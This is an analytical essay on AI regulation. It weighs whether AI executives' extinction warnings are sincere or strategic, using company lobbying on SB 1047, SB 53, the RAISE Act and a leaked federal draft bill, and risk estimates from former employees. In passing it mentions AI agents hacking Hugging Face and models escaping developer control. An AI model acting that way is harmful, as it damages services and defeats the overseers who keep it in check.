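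Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing offers little to people who aren't investors. That is a fair criticism of the law, which requires companies to tell buyers what might reduce the value of their shares but doesn't require anyone to publish an equally careful account for people who own no shares.

### Coxon, Hubinger and belief inside the companies

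When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while keeping his job. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The State of AI reports that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from current models was low but worried about what might follow them.

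Coxon was describing the private beliefs of people he had worked among, while Hubinger was stating his own. Both statements were awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and responded by pointing to its safety tests and scaling policy. Neither man had an obvious reason to invent the fear. Coxon did gain a large audience, but he could probably have had a comfortable career without one.

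Other former employees have taken similar risks. Alexander notes that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Some others who left OpenAI may have kept quiet because of such agreements, so their silence is hard to interpret.

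These statements make very unlikely the version of the strategic reading in which companies invented the danger to sell products. Hundreds of researchers would have to be keeping that secret, including people who resigned in anger and would have every reason to expose it. At least some of the people who build these systems, including senior ones, are frightened of what may come next.

The statements are much weaker evidence about why executives give warnings. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, so its staff would be worried whatever its leaders thought. A strategic chief executive might even prefer such employees, because they work hard for a cause and make the company's warnings more convincing. Suppose the chance of finding frightened senior researchers is 90% at a company with sincere leaders and 70% at one with strategic leaders. Finding such researchers would raise the probability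 that the leaders are sincere from 50% to only 56%.

Coxon complained that his former colleagues were "gambling with our lives" even though they shared his fear. He did not accuse them of faking it.

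## What do companies do when a binding rule is proposed?

A proposed law can work as screening only if it has some chance of passing. Between 2022 and 2026, legislators in Europe and the United States proposed enough such rules for observers to compare what the companies asked for.

### The EU's AI Act

Using documents obtained from the European Commission, Billy Perrigo of TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In September 2022 OpenAI had sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Under the draft law, developers of high-risk systems had to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. One proposed amendment would have extended these requirements to systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. OpenAI opposed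 the amendment, and the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left it out but gave developers of such models some lighter duties.

The report appeared five weeks after Altman asked the Senate for regulation, which made him look like a hypocrite. But OpenAI had written the paper eight months before he testified, and about a much weaker model than the ones he wanted to license. Someone who feared future models could sincerely object to strict duties on GPT-3, which posed no risk of escaping human control. A company acting strategically would also prefer rules on models it has not built to rules on the ones it sells. So the paper shows that OpenAI wanted light regulation of its current products, but reveals little about whether Altman feared later models.

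The final law put duties on the developers of the most capable models. When the Commission published a voluntary code in July 2025 to help companies comply, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest. That choice fits his warnings fairly well, but signing committed these companies to little extra, because the legal duties applied to them anyway.

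### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Early versions also created a state agency to oversee developers and let the attorney general sue before any harm had happened.

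Anthropic asked Wiener in July to remove the agency and most of the enforcement before harm, and to rely instead on holding companies liable after a catastrophe. He accepted many of the changes. In August Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of its own, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a state law might drive engineers out of California. Each reading can explain every company's position:

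| Company or executive | Position | Sincere explanation | Strategic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | A national danger needs a national law | Congress was unlikely to pass one soon |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | A milder bill had a better chance | The amendments removed the parts most likely to affect it |
| Google | Opposed | A badly designed law would slow useful research | The law would cost it money |
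| Meta | Opposed | Developers cannot control what others do with downloadable models | Its strategy depended on giving models away |
| Musk | Supported | He had warned about AI for over a decade | The law would also bind OpenAI, which he was suing |

These positions are better evidence than most because nobody knew in August whether Newsom would sign the bill. Anthropic and Musk supported it although it would have covered Anthropic and xAI, while their largest competitors fought it. Musk gave up less, since he posted only one message and xAI was still well behind its rivals.

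Anthropic's amendments are harder to reconcile with its warnings than its final letter is. The company had asked Wiener to weaken enforcement before harm occurs. That kind of enforcement matters most if AI might kill everyone, because no one would survive to bring a lawsuit afterwards. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked, so a new agency might impose the wrong ones. This argument is reasonable, but a company that simply wanted to avoid inspections could have made it too.

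In the December post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei describes what happened in private. He says Anthropic concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Amodei wrote several alternative structures for the bill, drafted most of the letter proposing amendments and tried to persuade other companies to drop their opposition. He thinks these efforts nearly worked. He also telephoned the governor to repeat Anthropic's support. He says one investor threatened him like a mafioso to make Anthropic oppose the bill outright.

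If this account is accurate, Anthropic spent effort and goodwill, mostly out of public view, on a bill that would have bound it. Wiener, Newsom and the other companies could confirm or deny most of it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because he thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger.

OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because Congress should act instead. If that was its reason, it should have asked Congress for something comparable. In March 2025 it instead proposed to the new Trump administration that companies cooperate with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state laws in return. OpenAI could reply that this was the most anyone could get from that administration. But its objection had been about which level of government made the rules, and its own federal proposal was much weaker than the state bill.

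### Laws that mostly require disclosure

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but the state gains no power to stop a model.

Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, explaining that it would legally require practices that the leading companies already followed. This seems to support Karpf's complaint that Amodei asks only for rules Anthropic already meets. But Anthropic also pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had similar practices, so the law would give it little advantage over them. Because Anthropic already followed these practices, endorsing the bill did it little harm, apart from some hostility in Washington.

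OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company would ask for this if it wanted to avoid duplicate paperwork, but also if it preferred an agreement it could leave. Neither OpenAI nor Meta endorsed the bill, which Newsom signed on 29 September.

The final law was weaker than Wiener's earlier versions. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. Amodei gives a similar account, but says that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which Wiener's team used, and that Wiener then had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would be neutral.

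New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said publicly that he worried it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote it, replied that it covered only large companies. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature bring it close to SB 53, remove the ban on releasing such models, and lower the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result and asked for a federal law.

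Their welcome is almost useless as evidence because it came after the outcome was settled and the most demanding provisions were gone. Clark objected while the stronger version could still become law. His objection shows that Anthropic hesitated over a strong bill that had already passed both chambers, though it does not prove that the company wanted a weak one.

OpenAI and Anthropic openly disagreed over a bill in Illinois. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had backed SB 3444, which would shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, although it would have protected Anthropic as much as OpenAI. Its opposition was consistent with its 2024 proposal to rely on liability. OpenAI's support for the bill is some of the clearest evidence that its warnings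 are strategic. An executive who sincerely feared catastrophe might accept transparency requirements in place of liability, but would presumably want developers to do more than publish a report in return for immunity from claims over mass deaths.

Illinois later passed a different law, SB 315. Amodei calls it the strongest in the country and believes Anthropic played a key part in it. He also says the company pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. A company that had endorsed SB 53 only to look responsible would have had little reason to ask five more states for stricter rules. Legislators in those states would know how hard Anthropic pushed.

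### Preemption and campaign money

Companies that dislike state laws can fight them one by one or ask Congress to override them all. In 2025 House Republicans tried to ban states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of overriding state laws tried again that autumn and failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

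A person can support federal preemption without being cynical, since fifty different laws are expensive to follow and AI crosses state borders. But it matters what would replace the state laws. Overriding them without a federal replacement, as the ten-year ban would have done, removes the only binding American rules on catastrophic risk. An executive who believed the warnings would have trouble defending that, and Amodei's opposition is modest evidence that he does believe them. He thinks his opposition is part of the reason some government departments have been so hostile to Anthropic.

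Both sides then spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single, light national framework, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Meta set up its own groups, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

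These sums reveal preferences better than speeches do because they can change who writes the laws. Brockman and his wife personally gave $25 million, so nobody can attribute the choice to OpenAI's lawyers. Less than a year before he and Altman proposed limits on how capable AI may become, he was paying to defeat the candidate who wrote a safety law, though he could argue that a patchwork of state laws would give China the lead. That history makes their proposal look less like a long-held conviction.

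Anthropic's $20 million gift was about 0.2% of its annual recurring revenue at the end of 2025. A company hoping to profit from regulation would gladly have paid that much, so the gift shows that Anthropic wanted rules but not why. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly in November's midterm elections and the pro-safety groups did well.

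Critics also complain that Amodei lobbies so much. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) collects angry responses to his December post. Some commenters asked why the head of a private company should design the country's laws, and others suspected that he wanted to suppress downloadable models that threaten Anthropic's business. But if he had left the drafting to others, people could have accused him of warning about a catastrophe and doing nothing to prevent it.

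### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw both AI that surpasses humans and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in November.

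Amodei wrote later that month that stopping or pausing development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Even a strong supporter of a ban could agree that it is infeasible, since that is a forecast about politics and rival countries. But "undesirable" means that he would reject a ban even if it could pass. He could sincerely believe in the danger and still oppose a ban, because he also thinks that careful developers can make the risk very small. However, a company would oppose a ban that would end its business whatever its executives believed about the risk.

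This bill had no prospect of becoming law because Republicans controlled Congress, so opposing it required no sacrifice. Rejecting it is therefore nearly as uninformative about sincerity as endorsing it would have been.

Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. That ban will be harder to dismiss because Amodei has himself proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic treats some form of it as essential to the business in its prospectus, so a ban would force the company to say exactly how much self-improvement it is willing to give up.

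### The draft that Politico published

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This is the most useful case because outsiders could compare Anthropic's private requests with its public statements.

In June Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, which called for mandatory testing and for giving the government power to block dangerous models. Quartz reported that the company wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI issued a federal blueprint on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. At about the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a broader bill that would override state laws for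 three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* calls Anthropic's timing deliberate, since the company was preparing to list its shares and fighting the Pentagon in court. It probably was, but anyone who wants to influence a law, for whatever reason, speaks up while Congress is writing it.

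#### How the draft would have worked

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim, whose criticism comes below, describe the procedure:

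1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves as qualified. A developer may pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. The evaluators examine the developer and its models. If they find an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, they must tell Commerce within 72 hours.
3. Commerce cannot order the developer to stop. It has to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings.
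4. The court decides every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public.

Imminence is a harder condition to meet than the threshold of fifty casualties, which is low for a law meant to prevent the end of humanity. An official who shared Amodei's fear that AI agents might soon take over the internet could hardly prove to a judge that a particular model was about to do it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, so to block a successor, Commerce would have had to show that something much worse was imminent.

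The procedure mattered more because the federal draft would have preempted state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It left child safety and civil rights laws in place. Anthropic was proposing to replace a state law that Amodei takes some credit for. It could defend this if the federal law was better, and the draft did cover the whole country and include a blocking power that SB 53 lacks.

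#### The FRONTIER Act

The obvious comparison was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with sponsors from both parties. It came out of the broader bill Obernolte had drafted with Trahan (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Developers' duties under the act increase with their size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

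Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the two. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models | Evaluators who meet standards and licensing requirements | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden, with exceptions such as child safety | Much the same |
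| State legislatures and courts suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Does not rule this out | Rules this out |
| Developers' security, loss of containment and AI that does AI research | Weaker provisions | Better provisions |

The last row is harder to explain as strategy, because a company that wanted only to protect itself had no need to add duties about models escaping or automating research. Anthropic has as much to lose from those duties as any other company.

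#### The critics

Hashim thought the draft showed Anthropic's business interests outweighing its concern for safety. He objected most to the draft's rigidity. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and with state laws overridden, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive within a year, and a company that expects such rapid change should want a law that can be adapted to it.

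Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, argued that if developers choose and pay their evaluators and nobody checks the evaluators' qualifications, the evaluators will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This could happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose a strict evaluator charges $5 million and asks for changes that delay a model by a month, while a lenient one charges $1 million and asks for none. A developer that cares about safety might still hire the strict evaluator, but a careless developer would hire the lenient one, and the law exists mainly to control careless developers.

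Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. He also thought it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is under existing law. That is a serious charge against a company that had called in June for a power to block such models. Calvin has also fought OpenAI over California's laws, so loyalty to a rival does not explain his anger.

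A less sinister motive may explain much of the draft. Anthropic had been through the Pentagon dispute and June's export controls, and Hashim thinks the draft reflects the company's wish for protection from "a capricious executive branch" that had targeted it. People who care about safety can reasonably fear a government that blocks models to punish its enemies. But that protection would also cover developers who deserved to be blocked.

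#### Cimino's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework into a bill, which a few congressional offices had wanted to see. He said it left out newer ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, because Anthropic was still working out how to write them as law.

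He gave way on preemption, saying Anthropic would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft had overridden state laws because some members of Congress will not vote for new rules unless those rules limit regulation somewhere else. On blocking, he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and said the draft left export controls and national security powers in place. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the damage threshold, which came from California law.

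Mowshowitz found this inadequate because a dangerous workplace threatens a limited number of people, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He argued that the government should be able to take a model down first and debate the decision afterwards. He also pointed out that under the workplace law Cimino had cited, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. Anthropic could have copied that feature if it wanted a comparable power.

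#### Amodei's answer

Bullock returned to the subject in December, writing that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about legislation and that people should now judge the company by its actions. Amodei replied in his long post, conceding that the preemption text was too broad and that Anthropic should not have made it look like a finished bill. He took responsibility for both mistakes, but said he had not read the draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. He said he had studied the text of SB 1047 closely, though, and that for a real federal campaign he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

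This is plausible, since chief executives do not read everything their staff send to Congress. But it does not fit well with Anthropic's statement in October, when a spokesperson called the draft "this bill" and described its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson may have been defending the ideas rather than the wording. Still, the company first presented the text as something for Congress to act on, then as a rough exercise after critics attacked it.

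Amodei had not read the draft, so he did not approve its worst sentences. But not having read it also weakens his other main claim, that Anthropic advocates the same things in every setting and that its private requests match its published framework. He can vouch for what he intended, but he could not have known in October whether the draft matched it, and by his own account it did not match on preemption.

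The mismatch favoured Anthropic. Suppose an honest drafting error would favour the company half the time, and a mismatch shaped by its interests always would. An observer who started from even odds should then raise the probability that interest shaped the text to 67%. The favourable wording on evaluators and courts adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same cautious lawyers may have produced all of it. Interest can also shape a text without deceit, since lawyers protect their employer by habit and a chief executive who trusts his company may not think to check their wording.

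### Was the draft weak because it had to be?

Amodei's broader defence is that Anthropic asks for the strongest law it thinks can pass. The legislative record gives this some support. CSIS, a Washington think tank, studied legislation up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones resembling what companies already did became law. Passing federal law was even harder. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

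SB 1047 was hard to pass largely because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so none of them can point to its failure as proof that strong laws are unrealistic. Anthropic can make that argument more credibly because it supported the bill in the end, although its objections had already made the bill milder.

The trouble is that sincere and strategic advocates can both say that they prefer a weak bill that can pass to a strong one that cannot. Suppose that a strong law would reduce the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points and a weak one by one point. A company has enough influence to campaign for only one of them:

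| | How much the company's support raises the bill's chance of passing | Expected reduction in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bill | From 40% to 60% | 0.2 points |
| Strong bill, while it is a long shot | From 1% to 2% | 0.04 points |
| Strong bill, when the vote is close | From 45% to 55% | 0.4 points |

When a strong bill has little chance of passing, a sincere company should back a weaker alternative, and so would a company that only wanted the cheapest rule. Support for the weaker bill therefore doesn't show whether a company is sincere. Once the vote on the strong bill is close, the sincere company should switch to supporting it, while the strategic company has more reason than ever to promote the weaker bill, because it now needs something to stop the strong one.

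Weak laws can also prevent strong ones. Suppose a weak law adds one point of safety, a strong law would add four, and the strong law has a 30% chance of passing within a few years. If the weak law's broad preemption reduces that chance to zero, it gives up 1.2 points of expected safety to gain one. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft would block stronger laws in this way, when the public was alarmed and stronger state laws were on the way. A sincere advocate who settles for a weak law should therefore try to make it temporary or easy to strengthen. The draft gave Commerce no power to strengthen its standards, and feasibility is a poor excuse for leaving that power out unless opponents had demanded the omission.

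The same question applies to each provision a compromise leaves out: did an opponent whose vote was needed object to it, or would it mainly have burdened the company? Preemption is fairly easy to explain as a concession, because Cimino could point to members of Congress who insisted on it. Letting evaluators certify themselves is harder to explain that way. The FRONTIER Act, which had sponsors from both parties, already required evaluators to be licensed, so licensing was not too radical for a Republican to propose. That bill had not passed either, and Anthropic may have heard objections in private, but if so, it could name them.

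The midterm elections provided a test similar to the one the 1964 election provided for Medicare, because they changed which laws could pass without changing how dangerous AI was. Democrats won both houses. Stanton notes that they could pass an AI law in the next Congress, though the White House may not welcome it and President Trump can veto it. On 30 November Amodei proposed much stricter rules than the October draft, with embedded evaluators and mandatory waits before a company uses new models for AI research. In December he added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed.

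A sincere advocate who had been limited by what was feasible would do this. So might a company that saw preemption becoming less likely and wanted allies in the new majority, much like the business groups of 1965. The comparison may not be clean, for two reasons. Before the election, Anthropic had promised to narrow the preemption text under pressure from critics, and Amodei had published the first version of his ideas on pacing in September. But a company that only wanted to limit the damage would not have needed to propose waiting periods that no legislature was about to impose. Conservatives gave the proposals little encouragement. In National Review, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described their reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

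Amodei told Bullock that Anthropic would support the measures in his November essay and that this would soon be clear. Such a promise is easy to make in December 2026, when no bill containing those measures is near a vote. It would be harder to keep if Congress came within a few votes of requiring licensed evaluators and a 60-day wait. A sincere company would then lobby for the bill in private as well as in public and accept some wording it disliked. If Anthropic instead concluded that the text needed another year of work, it could no longer excuse itself by saying that the measures had no chance of passing. OpenAI would face the same choice over a law that turned Altman and Brockman's limits on capability into legal duties, and Google, Meta and xAI would have to take a position on both bills.

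## Do the warnings follow the speaker's interest?

If executives warn about AI because the warnings benefit them, people with nothing to gain from the companies should worry less than the executives do, and an executive should stop giving warnings once they no longer help. People with very different stakes have given their views on the risk, some of them before they had companies to promote.

### Scott Alexander's case

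In October 2026 Alexander called the advertising, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence about outside experts comes mainly from a 2024 survey, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely they think it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A majority put the chance at 10% or more, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

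The 2023 survey used very similar methods and had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one version of that survey's extinction question. Researchers may have grown more worried by 2024, but the wording also affects the answers, since another version of the question had a median of 10% in 2023.

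A low response rate can skew a survey's results if worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and sending an invitation that did not mention risk. In 2023 the researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. By contrast, people who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50%.

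Critics have faulted the survey, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough guesses. A probability from someone who has barely considered a question is not much use as a forecast, but these answers show that people with no AI company to promote can take the danger seriously.

It is less clear whether outsiders are "just as concerned". *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may expect faster progress because they see unreleased models, because the value of their shares depends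 on it, or because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join such companies.

Even if outsiders were as worried as insiders, that would be stronger evidence about the risk than about the executives' motives. The academics would have given the same answers whether or not Altman believed his own warnings, and a company looking for a profitable warning would have good reason to choose one that independent experts already endorse.

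### What they said before they had companies

Statements that executives made before they helped found AI companies are more direct evidence of their own views. Alexander links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligence could destroy humanity, about how to deal with that risk. Amodei did not work in technology then, and it was eight years before he helped found Anthropic. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI.

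Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", according to the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the March 2023 letter that asked for a moratorium. His statement is the weakest evidence of the three, because by that summer he was already planning OpenAI with Musk, who shared his fear and could fund it.

Amodei's 2013 discussion is strong evidence that he almost certainly did not invent his fear to sell Claude. It does not explain why he says particular things now, since an executive may choose to voice a long-standing fear only when doing so helps the company. There were no bills on frontier AI in 2013, so the discussion cannot show whether he would have preferred licensed evaluators to ones who certify themselves. Self-interest can most easily influence choices like that one. People who feared AI were also the most likely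 to found companies devoted to making it safe, so it is unsurprising that the founders of those companies feared it early.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, years before Meta had a chatbot to sell. If Amodei's record shows that he believes his warnings, Zuckerberg's is some evidence that he believes his reassurances. But Zuckerberg may already have had a motive to play down the risk. In his book *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

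The argument that warning about risk would be a foolish strategy depends on when the executives supposedly adopted it. In May 2023 Altman's warnings won him a friendly reception in the Senate, and the licences he proposed would probably have suited the company with the best model. By late 2026 the president was calling such warnings a hoax, and two members of Congress had proposed to outlaw the most advanced AI. Companies do pursue bad plans, so the warnings could still be a foolish strategy. But an executive who cared only about advantage had much less reason to warn in 2025 than in 2023, so it is harder to explain those who kept warning through that period as acting strategically.

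### People who left

Some people who had a stake in an AI company gave it up and kept warning about the risk. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but this is true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google, where he had worked for a decade. Leaving was a fairly small sacrifice for him, since he was 75 and already famous, and he has said that age was one of his reasons.

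Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more. By his own account, the shares he might have lost by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. In the separation condition, *c* was very large for him. He could hardly have expected a career in nonprofits to make up for losing the shares, although his reputation has grown and his organisation now depends partly on public concern about AI.

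Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to start a nonprofit. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British government's AI Security Institute, is about as pessimistic. He puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

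If executives exaggerated the danger to sell AI, one would expect them to give higher estimates than people who have nothing to sell. Among the best-known figures the reverse is true:

| Who | Connection to an AI company | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% |
| Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | About 50%, soon after AI reaches human level |
| Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% |
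| Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10% to 50% |
| Researchers surveyed in 2024 | Mostly academics | At least 10%, for more than half of them |
| Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10% to 25% |
| Musk | Runs xAI | 10% to 20% |

These people were not all estimating the same thing. Irving meant everyone's death, while Musk meant only that AI "goes bad". The table also over-represents people who left AI companies worried, because newspapers rarely report the departures of people who weren't. Still, it fits poorly with the idea that the warnings are advertising, and better with the idea that executives believe in the danger but understate how much of it comes from their own work.

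Many of those who left still feared AI but no longer believed that their company made the world safer. Self-interest may have sustained that belief while they worked there. But the pattern could also arise because people who lose the belief are more likely to resign. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know whether employees who left for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a move abroad, changed their minds afterwards.

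### Executives who dismiss the risk

Jensen Huang has at least as much money at stake as Amodei, and he calls the worries "made up". He told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's orders, and the company would gain little from a warning by Huang.

Critics who discount Amodei's warnings because of his shares should discount Huang's reassurances for the same reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Huang would dismiss the risk 95% of the time if he thought AI was safe, and 70% of the time if he thought it was dangerous but wanted to protect his sales. Someone who saw a 50% chance that he thinks AI is safe should raise it to only about 58% after hearing him dismiss the risk. Even with numbers much more favorable to Huang, his opinion would be weak evidence about the risk.

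The heads of the largest technology companies mostly sound like Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Sundar Pichai of Google said the biggest risk could be missing out, while Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity to deal with the dangers. In a 2024 interview, Zuckerberg took the threat of bioweapons seriously but described deception by AI as a longer-term, theoretical risk. Nadella, Pichai and Zuckerberg all run companies with large established businesses that regulation could disrupt.

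If warning of extinction were an effective way to sell AI, companies such as Microsoft would presumably do it too, since they also sell AI. A critic can reply that such warnings help sell AI only for specialists like Anthropic, which compete on a reputation for care. That is possible, but anyone who attributes both Amodei's warnings and Nadella's calm to self-interest needs to predict which companies will warn.

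The idea that warnings follow the speaker's interest has particular trouble explaining disagreements inside one company. At Microsoft, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement, but Nadella did not. The Future of Life Institute notes that Hassabis and Shane Legg, who helped found DeepMind, regularly discuss extreme risks, while Google's leaders do not. Hassabis told The Guardian in 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Google's share price affects Hassabis and Pichai in much the same way. As chief executive, Pichai has to reassure shareholders in a way that Hassabis, as head of a laboratory, does not, but Hassabis could have kept quiet without harming himself.

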